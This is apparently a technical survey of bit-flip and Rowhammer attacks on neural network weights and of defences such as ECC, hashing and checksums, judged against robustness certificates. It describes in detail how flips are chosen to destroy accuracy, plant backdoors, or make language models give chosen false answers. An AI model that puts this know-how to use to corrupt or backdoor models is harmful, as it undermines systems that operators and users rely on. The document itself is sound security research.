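An attacker who knows a network's weights can do much more damage than by flipping bits at random. The attacker picks a quantity to change, such as the network's average error, and calculates which bits affect it most. The calculation relies on the gradient, which lists the rate at which the quantity changes with each weight and is also used in training to improve the network. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the whole list, even for billions of weights.

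### Why a search finds what chance misses

If a network stores a weight as an integer with step size $s$, flipping the bit worth $2^k$ changes the weight by $\pm s\,2^k$. If $g$ is the derivative of the chosen quantity with respect to that weight, the quantity changes by roughly $\pm s\,2^k g$. A search can therefore use the gradient to rank every bit in the network at once. The ranking is only an estimate, because derivatives describe small changes and a flip can be large. Most searches therefore also test the highest-ranked bits by running the altered network.

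In the 4-bit network, suppose the attacker wants to reduce class 1's lead of 1/7 at (1, 1). The two flips with the largest estimated effects, 8/7 each, are the two sign flips in the output layer that make class 2 win everywhere in the region. The next largest would reduce the lead by only about 0.11, too little to change the class at that input. A random choice among the 32 flips would hit one of the top two one time in 16.

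The same ranking misses the sign flip that turns −3 into 5. Neuron 1 is off at every input in the certified region, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect there, and the derivatives for those weights are zero. Yet this flip makes class 2 win in 15% of the region. Such a search can prove that a damaging fault exists, but it can't rule one out. For the same reason, the number of flips a search needs is only an upper limit on the smallest number that would cause the damage.

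### Destroyed accuracy

The first searches on quantised networks were meant to make a classifier useless. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Flipping a median of 13 of the network's 93 million bits over five trials lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attack took 11 flips on the larger ResNet-50 and 17 on the older AlexNet.

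On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of flips needed and whether the weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits. This is further reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that lower precision makes networks more robust. The position of the flips mattered a great deal. In another CIFAR-10 classifier, 20 flips in the first layer, where errors pass through every later layer, reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%.

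The 500 trials in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) give an idea of how rare the worst bits are. In each trial, every bit in the main layers of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, had a 0.0003 probability of flipping, which meant roughly 200,000 flips. The flips ruined the model in only 26 trials, and flipping a single bit could reproduce such a failure. If every failure came from one such bit, the 5.2% failure rate implies that about 180 of the roughly 680 million bits could each ruin the model, or one in nearly four million.

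An attacker may not need any data to find damaging bits. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, chose which sign bits to flip in floating-point networks from the stored weights alone, without running the network. Two sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. With ten flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy, although many of these networks withstood 100,000 random sign flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* had found sign flips mostly harmless, which is true for a typical weight, but the damaging flips tend to be in large weights near the input.

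### Language models that fail after one flip

A few bit flips can severely damage a language model, even though it has far more parameters than an image classifier. Galil and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two sign flips, in two different experts, reduced its score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero. The model repeated stock phrases instead of solving the problems.

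The same study provides some evidence of how much random bit flips harm large language models. After 27 random sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70%, and an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 94% to 92% after 100 such flips. In one reported case, however, flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%. One case doesn't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that many of the enormous weights that random exponent flips create would ruin a model's answers.

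A huge weight is easy to spot, however, and can crash the program. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) therefore allowed only flips that keep the weight within the range of values already in its layer. One such flip pushed each of seven BF16 language models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, below chance on both a multiple-choice exam and a sentiment test. When the search could alter only 8-bit integer weights, a single flip succeeded in 11 of 14 cases. The search took less than 18 minutes on one graphics processor for the largest model.

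Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs and measured accuracy on only 100 examples, but a drop to zero is too large for sampling error to explain. Flips selected using the exam also reduced two models' scores to zero on sentiment analysis and school mathematics, and roughly halved their scores on simple science questions.

Results for single flips depend heavily on the model and the search method. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the 64 bits ranked highest by each of five earlier methods and flipped them one at a time in models with 8-bit weights. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits from the best ranking cut exam accuracy by at least half. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the five rankings found no such bit but the fifth found three, so a failed search does not show that a model has no damaging bits.

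Counting the flips that halved accuracy can understate the damage to Llama-2-7B. Hardly any did, but the model scored only 47.1% before the attack and guessing gives 25%, so a model reduced to guessing would have lost just 47% of its accuracy and would not count as halved. The damage is clearer in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which rose from 8.4 to more than 1,000 for 61 of the 64 bits from one ranking.

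### Changed behaviour

Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, searched for flips that send one class of images to a wrong label of the attacker's choice, which is harder to notice than a collapse of the whole model. In ResNet-18, an average of 27 flips made the network label every hen in the test images a goose, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 59%. The test used 25 hen photographs, and the number of flips varied widely between the three trials. Any certificate that a hen photograph keeps its label would be false for the altered network, even for the unmodified photograph. The ten-point loss of accuracy is noticeable, but someone who tested the network on a few other animals could easily miss it.

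Attacks on language models can have more specific goals. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used between 3 and 14 flips to make three models give chosen false answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain. The false answers, such as William Henry Harrison for the president, were already somewhat plausible to the models. For Qwen3-8B, four flips were enough for two plausible answers, but two invented names took 32. The larger attack also did more harm to the model's other abilities. Its score on a reading test was 0.52 afterwards, compared with 0.76 after the four-flip attack. Two questions are too few to tell how well the method would work in general.

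In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change models' opinions rather than single answers. They report that a few flips made models favour one cola brand over another or question climate science, with limited effect on other tasks. They also offer a proof that only a small share of bits can matter for such an attack, but it assumes that the score has no slope or curvature with respect to most weights, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

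Other flips leave the answers roughly right but keep the model from stopping. Lin and colleagues studied the router of mixture-of-experts models, the component that chooses the experts for each token. Some experts are active mainly when the model is about to end its answer, and flips in the router can steer the model away from them. In Mixtral, the team flipped three bits for each of 37 experts. The model's accuracy on a sentiment test did not fall, but its answers became about 51 times as long on average, which would raise the bill for customers who pay by the token.

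The "infinite" loops in that paper's title are answers that reach a length limit, set at 1,024 tokens in these tests. The headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from disabling experts directly in software rather than from flipping bits. Bit flips produced even larger increases in one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but they also cut its accuracy on the sentiment test from 92% to 2% or less.

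### Robustness removed while accuracy stays

The attacks most relevant to certificates aim to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. Routine tests would show normal accuracy, but the certified property might no longer hold. Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) searched for bit flips with this effect in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*.

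The researchers began with four small classifiers with 8-bit weights and made them more robust through adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training images. They then searched for bit flips that lower a measure of robustness while keeping the network's error on clean images almost the same.

| Network and images | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robustness before adversarial training | Robustness after it | Robustness after the flips | Drop caused by the flips |
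|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, MNIST | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 | 60% |
| FCN-2, MNIST | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 | 73% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 | 60% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 71% |

Flipping no more than 0.006% of the bits lowered the robustness measure by 60% to 73%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every network. The flips removed 81% to 89% of the robustness gained from adversarial training, so the networks remained somewhat more robust by this measure than before the training.

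How much this says about certificates depends on the measure. Ghavami and colleagues start from a natural definition, the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network labels differently. That distance is hard to compute, so they assume that it is proportional to the gap between the two highest class probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and define robustness as

$$\rho=\text{the average over all images } x \text{ of }\ \frac{p_1(x)-p_2(x)}{\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

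where $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the length of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a lead of 4, which the usual conversion into probabilities turns into a gap of 0.96. If a fault divides every score by five, the lead falls to 0.8 and the gap to 0.38, so the measure drops by 61%. But no input's label changes, and the distance to the nearest misclassified image stays the same. The margin is five times smaller but still positive, so the certified property holds. A network that has only become less confident can therefore show a drop as large as some of those in the table.

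The published values also don't fit the formula. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, so the measure could hardly exceed 0.11, yet one of the MNIST networks scores 0.716. Ghavami and colleagues must have rescaled the images or computed something else, and they don't explain which. They may have divided the distance itself by the length of the image, as the DeepFool paper did. DeepFool, the attack that Ghavami and colleagues used to craft adversarial images, estimates the distance by finding a nearby image that gets a different label.

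If the values are distances of that kind, the result is much stronger, because the nearest adversarial image that the attack could find would be 60% to 73% closer after the flips. A few printed examples support this reading. In some, the protected network labels a crafted image correctly and the altered one does not. In others, a visibly smaller disturbance is enough to fool the altered network. But the study doesn't report what share of crafted images fooled the networks. It also doesn't include random flips for comparison, although they would probably have had little effect.

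Under either reading, the measure is an empirical estimate and not a certified radius, which is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. The distance to the adversarial image that an attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, and a certified radius is a lower bound. If flips bring an adversarial image closer than the radius certified before the flips, the certificate is false for the altered network. Showing this would require the attack's distance and the certified radius for the same image, but the study contains no certificates.

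### Certified accuracy after bit flips

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier can certify. It was 66.04% for the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification competition. A researcher could measure it, flip some bits, and run the verifier again. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, and a search of preprints in December 2026 found no study of certified accuracy or certified radius under bit flips.

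Several studies come close to measuring how the most damaging bit flips affect certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) examines certified radii that are too large because of rounding, rather than bit flips. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives the smallest weight change that can break a network's robustness, for weights that vary continuously. Tsai and colleagues tested a convolutional CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 58.7% to 13.1% when a search was allowed to change each weight by up to 0.001, but they measured ordinary rather than certified accuracy.

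Zhang and colleagues come closest, having proved that some digit classifiers tolerate any fault in one parameter. This is compatible with the results of Ghavami and colleagues, whose searches flipped 30 to 101 bits spread over many weights, because the harm from separate faults can accumulate. For example, if no fault in one parameter can reduce the margin by more than a tenth, the network tolerates any one such fault, but eleven well-chosen faults together might still break the property.

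The networks also differed. BFAVerifier's experiments used fully connected networks without convolutional layers, while Ghavami and colleagues used adversarially trained networks. A proof concerns one region, whereas the robustness measure is an average over a whole dataset. That average could fall by 60% while many individual images remained safe, or stay the same while a few certified images became vulnerable.

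### Knowledge and control that the attacks assume

Nearly all these searches assume that the attacker knows every weight, can compute gradients and has some sample inputs. Rakin and colleagues' attack on ImageNet classifiers worked with 256 images, and Galil and colleagues' simplest method needs only the weights. Knowing the weights is a realistic assumption for the many models whose developers publish them, and training such a model further doesn't necessarily protect it. Wang and colleagues chose bits in Mistral-7B and flipped those at the same positions in three models that combine it with image recognition. Of the 64 bits from the best ranking, 62 or 63 at least halved accuracy in these models too, although their weights may differ from the original's.

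The other assumption is that the attacker can flip any chosen bit and leave the rest alone. Most of the results above come from changing the stored number in software. Wang and colleagues do not study the physical attack, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run theirs on a live machine. In real memory only some cells can flip, often in just one direction, and the attacker has to get the right weight into one of them.

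This restriction protects a network less when many other bits would serve the attacker equally well. In language models in BF16, Guo and colleagues tested only 100 candidate bits per model and found between 8 and 53 that could each push the exam score below random guessing. When they excluded the part of one model that contained most of these bits, they found 18 more elsewhere.

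## Rowhammer experiments on real memory

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports that Rowhammer could flip only 381,962 cells, or 0.036% of the total, in 128 megabytes of DDR3, an older type of main memory. About half of these cells flipped only from 0 to 1, and the rest only from 1 to 0.

In the 4-bit network, three of the 32 possible flips make class 2 win. Two of them change a sign bit from 1 to 0, and the third changes one from 0 to 1. If the network were stored at a random location in that memory, the chance that at least one of the three bits lay on a cell that flips in the required direction would be about one in 1,900.

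An attacker can improve these odds by influencing where in memory the network is stored. Computers allocate memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, so the attacker needs a physical page with a weak cell in the right position. Tol and colleagues calculated that 128 megabytes of memory almost certainly contain such a page if the attack needs to flip one particular bit. The chance is 3% for two particular bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. These figures are probably too high. The calculation assumes 34 weak cells per page, although 381,962 flips over 32,768 pages average about 12. It also assumes that every weak cell can flip in whichever direction the attack needs. Correcting both assumptions lowers the chance for two bits to about 0.1%.

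Flipping bits that a search has selected from all over a large network is therefore much easier than flipping several bits close together. The difficulty depends on the chip, as the average number of flips per page ranged from 1 to 109 across 20 chips.

### Backdoors made with Rowhammer

In most experiments on real memory, the attacker has tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. For an image classifier, the trigger is a pattern added to the image. The success rate is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen label, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary images.

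Tol and colleagues designed a backdoor that needs at most one bit flip per memory page. On real hardware, they used ten flips to install it in ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.2 million bits of weights. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 92% with 89% clean accuracy, while its introduction gives 94% and 91%.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips needed to one in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their attack, OneFlip, succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on average and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.06%. Li and colleagues explain that flipping the top exponent bit makes the whole network fail, while flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight too little. OneFlip instead flips a lower exponent bit, which raises a small positive weight to between 1 and 2, as in the earlier example where 0.078125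 became 1.25. The trigger is a pattern that sends an unusually large signal through that weight. Ordinary images send a weaker signal, so their labels rarely change.

Those OneFlip figures describe a network in which the chosen bit flips and no other bit does. Real hammering also flips the other weak cells in the page. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three 8-gigabyte modules of DDR4, a newer type of main memory, from three manufacturers. Weak cells appeared in 7.1% of pages on the first module, 36.7% on the second and 60.9% on the third. To plant the backdoor of Tol and colleagues in VGG-16, a larger classifier, Roy and colleagues had to hammer 112 pages of the second module. The plan was one flip per page, but 3,409 bits flipped, about 30 per page.

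These extra flips are predictable because sustained hammering flips the same cells in a page every time. ROBBIN therefore designs the backdoor around all the flips that a given module will produce. It evaluates the flips in a page together and keeps only placements that raise the success rate without lowering clean accuracy too far. The table compares the three attacks on the same modules. Entries with several figures list them in the order of the modules.

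| Network and weights | Clean accuracy before | Attack | Success rate | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit integers | 90.7% | Tol and colleagues | 83.1% to 87.0% | 80.4% on average |
| | | Roy and colleagues | about 90% | 85.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit integers | 93.6% | Tol and colleagues | 62.8% to 63.1% | 91.8% on average |
| | | Roy and colleagues | above 90% | 91.4% on average |
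| ResNet-20, 32-bit floats | 90.2% | Li and colleagues, second and third modules | 83.2%, 66.7% | 77.7%, 64.2% |
| | | Roy and colleagues | about 90% | about 85% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit floats | 93.3% | Li and colleagues | 77.3%, 85.6%, 70.1% | 75.2%, 52.5%, 66.7% |
| | | Roy and colleagues | above 90% | above 85% |

OneFlip worked well for ResNet-20 on the first module, where weak cells are sparse. Elsewhere the extra flips did so much damage that the attack was no longer stealthy. VGG-16 on the second module lost 41 percentage points of clean accuracy. Roy and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and they used the same trigger size and position for every attack, which may not have suited OneFlip. But the extra flips come from the modules, so any attack that doesn't account for them will have the same problem.

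The success rates also overstate the effect of the flips. The trigger is a 10 × 10 patch in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. Without any flips, the patch produced the attacker's label for 62% of images when ResNet-20 had 8-bit weights and 49% when it had 32-bit weights. The flips therefore account for perhaps 30 to 40 of the 90 percentage points.

Flips in main memory can also affect a graphics processor (GPU) built into the main processor chip, because it reads weights directly from that memory. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used the ROBBIN method on such a machine, with between 70 and 1,701 flips per network. Across six combinations of network and number format, the success rate averaged 88.9%, and clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 86.3%. They tested only one Intel chip. The attacker must also be able to pause the victim's program, which Linux normally allows only the same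 user or an administrator to do.

### What the backdoors mean for certificates

A backdoor doesn't necessarily make a robustness certificate false. The corner patch in the ROBBIN experiments replaces nearly a tenth of the image, so it falls far outside a certificate that covers changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The network could misread every image with the patch and still satisfy the certified property around every clean image. Tol and colleagues, by contrast, limit how far the trigger may change any one pixel, the same kind of limit that defines a certified region. If their limit is no larger than the certified $\varepsilon$, each certified image that changes label when the trigger is added is a counterexample.

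The loss of clean accuracy is more direct evidence, because a certificate that an image keeps its correct label is false once the network misclassifies that image. None of these networks had certificates, but suppose a verifier had certified 66% of the test images, as for the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition, and an attack then reduced accuracy to the 52.5% in the table. At least 13% of all test images would then have a false certificate. A drop of six points, as in the BridgeHammer tests, is much weaker evidence, because the newly misclassified images could all be ones that were never certified.

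Rowhammer attacks can change more parameters than the existing proofs cover. BFAVerifier covers faults in one parameter, but the backdoor of Tol and colleagues needed ten flips in separate pages, and the BridgeHammer attacks changed at least 70 bits. Even an attack planned around a single flip may alter other weights in the same page, so a proof that the network tolerates any one-parameter fault isn't enough.

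In principle, knowing which memory cells are weak could also help a verifier. The 8-bit ResNet-20 occupies 66 pages, and the first module has 18,637 pages with weak cells, so there are about 1.2 million ways to place one page of the network on a page with weak cells. For a fixed way of hammering, each placement gives a known altered network that an ordinary verifier could check. Nobody seems to have tried this. The proof would apply only to that module and would need a complete map of its weak cells, and there would be far more combinations to check if several pages of the network were placed on weak pages at once.

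Roy and colleagues note that the file on disk still holds the clean weights, so checking the saved model won't reveal the damage. Running the verifier on that file would produce the original certificate again.

### Graphics processors with ECC off

Large networks usually run on separate graphics cards with their own memory. Workstation cards generally use GDDR memory, and many data-centre cards use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They hammered four banks, which are independent sections of a memory chip, on an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory and flipped eight bits, six of them from 0 to 1.

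The researchers tried four of these flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the four weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping either one could reduce ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%. The other two lined up with mantissa bits, and flipping them reduced no network's accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Each weight occupies two bytes, so a cell's position determines which bit it holds, whichever weight is stored there. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the attack had no strong effect on networks in that format.

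Not every enormous weight ruined a network. Lin and colleagues moved the network in memory 50 times, so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. With one of the exponent flips, the five networks lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after two tries and more than 99% after eight.

The attack also requires ECC to be off and the attacker and victim to take turns on one card, with their data in the same bank. Lin and colleagues point out that some arrangements prevent this, such as dividing the card's memory between users by channel or assigning the whole card to one customer. They found no flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

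Three more attacks followed in 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GeForge produced 18 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The three new attacks targeted page tables, the records the processor uses to find each program's data. A flip in the right entry can let an attacker read and write anything in the card's memory. The attacker can then replace every weight with any value, so the positions of weak cells no longer limit the damage and a proof about a small number of flips does not apply.

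GPUThor produced far more flips. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards, with ECC off, and counted between 18,192 and 94,389 flips per card, or about 72,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000 and 377,000 on the A5000. Even at the higher rate, only about one cell in 23,000 flips, but that is enough that an attacker no longer has to wait long for a useful one.

GPUThor found 57,247 flips in four banks on the A6000, while GPUHammer had found eight on the same model a year earlier, mostly because GPUThor hammered more intensely. A test that finds few or no flips is therefore weak evidence that a memory is safe, and a map of the memory's weak cells may be badly incomplete.

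### Errors that ECC does not correct

In the GPUHammer experiments, no block of data that ECC protects contained more than one flip, so ECC could have corrected them all, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on. Lin and colleagues counted thousands of times more flips across four cards with ECC off, and found 387 16-byte blocks containing two flips and two blocks containing three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the 387 and both blocks with three.

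The researchers tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because they rented the other three cards and the provider gave them no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* blurs this difference. It presents these errors as having occurred with ECC on, and reports that the full attack worked that way on all four cards.

On the A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one error that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value. From the pattern of errors, Lin and colleagues inferred that the card uses eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. That is half as many per data bit as in the server memory described earlier. (Guaranteed detection of every double error in 16 bytes takes nine check bits, so either the real code differs from this description or it misses some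 pairs.)

A detected error ends all running programs and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. Under continuous hammering, this happened about once an hour. Such a crash doesn't violate the certified property, because the network gives no output. A collision-avoidance system that gives no advice can still be dangerous, but robustness certificates don't address availability.

However, programs already running on the card can keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds after the error is detected. The hardware also still attempts a correction, which can add more wrong bits. Blocks that started with two flips ended up with between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average.

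The silent error was the triple-flip case described earlier. The hardware flipped a fourth bit and reported a successful correction, and the program kept running with four wrong bits. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights or eight 16-bit weights, so such an error could change up to four weights at once, which BFAVerifier's one-parameter proofs wouldn't cover.

One silent error in 95 is too few to establish a rate. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the silent share runs from about 0.03% to 6%. An attacker can also avoid the many crashes that might otherwise warn the operator. Lin and colleagues could locate usable double and triple errors in about four days without causing a crash. They then used the silent error to alter a page table and take full control of the host computer, with ECC on throughout. They didn't alter a network's weights this way, but someone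 with that degree of control could easily do so.

ECC has also failed in the main memory of servers. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory. The Hacker News (2025) describes their work as the first successful end-to-end attack on such machines.

### ECC as an assumption

Anyone who relies on ECC to keep a certified network's weights intact assumes that no block ever contains more wrong bits than the code can handle. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends first on the memory. The table gives the results for graphics cards.

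| Memory | Cards | Flips found | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A6000 | about 114,000 per gigabyte | 94 detected errors, 1 silent |
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | not tested |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, newer workstation cards | none | not tested |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | none | not tested |
| HBM2 | A30 | none | not tested |
| HBM2e | A100 | none, with the weaker GPUHammer patterns | not tested |

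The type of memory alone doesn't determine whether a card shows flips. The A10 has the same processor design and GDDR6 memory as three of the vulnerable cards, but it showed none. Lin and colleagues suggest that the cards without flips may have different built-in defences that would take more sophisticated hammering to defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper's list of tests includes no GDDR7 card. Both GDDR7 and recent versions of HBM correct some errors inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips but doesn't rule out larger errors.

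The risk also depends on who can run programs on the machine. If it runs only trusted software, nobody can hammer its memory, and only the risk of natural memory faults remains. On a shared card, the attacker may be another customer, but the card doesn't have to be shared. Lin and colleagues demonstrated their attack with ECC enabled on a card that one user had to themselves, so an untrusted program installed by that user could be enough.

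Besides stating that ECC is on, a certificate for a deployed network should therefore specify the memory, who can run code alongside the network, and the maximum number of wrong bits per block for which its argument holds. Operators who rent cards like the three in the GPUThor study may not even be able to turn ECC on.

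## Tests of protection for stored weights

Operators who cannot turn on ECC, or who doubt that it is enough, can add other protections. A certificate assumes that the machine computes $f(x;\theta)$, which requires it to read parameters equal to $\theta$ and do the arithmetic correctly. A protection's effect on the certificate depends on which of these conditions it restores. Many protections aim only to keep average accuracy high, which doesn't require either condition to hold.

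### Hashing the weights

A hash function turns a long list of numbers into a short code that almost always changes if the list does. The operator computes the code from the clean weights, keeps it somewhere safe, and later compares it with a code computed from the weights in memory.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used a hash that works through a layer one byte at a time. It combines the running code $h$ with the next byte $x$ by flipping the bits of $h$ wherever $x$ has a 1, which is written $h\oplus x$. It then looks up the result in a table $T$, a random ordering of the numbers 0 to 255:

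$$h \leftarrow T(h\oplus x).$$

If one 8-bit weight changes, the running code changes too. Every later step keeps different codes different, so the final code is wrong and the check always detects the fault. If several weights change, the last of them can by chance return the code to its correct value, which happens in about one case in 256.

In tests against the bit search by Rakin and colleagues, the method detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. It hashed only one to five layers per network, chosen by estimating where a change of sign would do the most harm. On the processor of a small embedded board, the check took at most 0.03% of the network's own running time.

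A certificate covers every parameter, but the largest number of layers hashed was five of the 53 in a MobileNet classifier, and a fault in any of the other 48 would go unnoticed. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the check covers, but the attack they tested doesn't use that knowledge. Hashing every layer takes little memory for a small network. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so one shared table and seven codes would take 263 bytes, about 2% of the network's size at 8 bits per parameter. The hash should also cover the biases and any scale factors.

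*Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, computes a 4-byte cryptographic hash of every weight matrix. A random change should go undetected only about once in four billion cases.

A matching code shows that the parameters equalled $\theta$ when the check ran. If the system checks once an hour, a flip affects half an hour of answers on average before a check detects it. The system could instead withhold each answer until the weights pass a check made after the computation. Since a flip in main memory persists, this check would also catch flips during the computation, provided it reads the same copy of the weights as the network did. It would still miss faults in the arithmetic.

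### Parity hidden in the weights

Hashing detects bit flips but cannot correct them. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) add an error-correcting code that needs no extra memory. They flip bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where flips reduce accuracy most. They then calculate parity bits over the top three to five bits of each weight in those layers, and use a secret key to write the parity bits into the low-order bits of less sensitive layers. The stronger version uses 88 parity bits for each group of 48 protected bits and can correct up to 12 errors.

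The table shows accuracy after repair when random flips hit the protected layers.

| Network and images | No flips | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, step sizes learned in training | 95.0% | 78.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
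| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The abstract reports a loss of about one percentage point for error rates up to 12%, but several of these rows show much larger losses. The recovery is still impressive, because an unprotected ResNet-18 does no better than guessing at an error rate of 8%.

These figures are for errors that stay within the protected layers and leave the parity intact. When flips also hit the layers that held the parity, the first network in the table scored 89.3% at an error rate of 12%. In a run that kept some parity inside the protected layers, the language model Qwen2.5-7B's exam score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at an error rate of 6%.

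The method also repaired damage from bit flips chosen by a search. Flipping 500 bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, and the repair brought it back to 94.9%. On ImageNet, with only a tenth of the weights protected, the code corrected every protected group, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also damaged unprotected weights.

The first difficulty for a certificate is that hiding parity bits in the weights changes the network. In Rahaman and colleagues' main setting, one 8-bit weight can hold five parity bits. Five bits have 32 possible patterns, so some weights must move by at least 16 low-order steps, an eighth of the largest weight, although the paper states that a weight moves by at most one step. The verifier therefore has to analyse the network after the parity bits are hidden.

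The second difficulty is that the repaired network usually still differs from the one before the flips. If the code covers only the top three bits of a weight, errors in the other five can leave the weight wrong by up to 31 steps. Some protected groups may also fail. At an error rate of 6%, the published failure probability is 3.4 in a million per group, and ResNet-18 has about 135,000 groups, so the chance that at least one fails is more than one in three. One failed group hardly affects accuracy, but it means the parameters are not $\theta$.

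The same paper describes a hardware checker that suits certificates better. It treats each block of 16 weights as one codeword, with 14 parity bits stored in the lowest bits of the weights. Any two valid codewords differ in at least five bits, so the checker detects every combination of up to four flips among the 126 bits it covers. The other two bits are lowest-order bits, so flipping one changes a weight by one step. The hardware checks weights as they move from memory to the multipliers, which removes the delay between checks. It only raises an alarm, so software must repair or reload the weights. In a circuit design for a small accelerator, the checker added 0.41% to the chip area and caused no delays.

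### Checksums on matrix products

Neither hashes nor parity in the weights can detect a flip inside a multiplier. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a common protection is a checksum on each matrix product. In the 4-bit network, the hidden weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are −7 and −3 for neuron 1, and 3 and 7 for neuron 2. Adding the two neurons' weights for each input gives −4 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the neurons' sums should therefore total −4 + 4 = 0, and the correct sums, −10 and 10, do. If a fault changes the 10 to 26, the total becomes 16 and the check fails.

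This also protects stored weights only if the program calculates the checksum before the flip occurs. Suppose a flip in memory turns the 3 into −5, so that the neurons' sums become −10 and 2. Their total is −8, but a checksum saved from the clean weights gives 0, so the check detects the flip. If the program instead recalculates the checksum from the altered weights, it also gets −8, and the check passes.

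In integer arithmetic, the two totals agree exactly unless a fault occurs, so the check misses only errors that cancel. In floating point, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a threshold. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set a threshold for BF16 by multiplying 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a graphics card, with a target of one false alarm per million products. The next test flipped one bit in a completed matrix product.

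| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| One of the four highest exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| One of the four lowest exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
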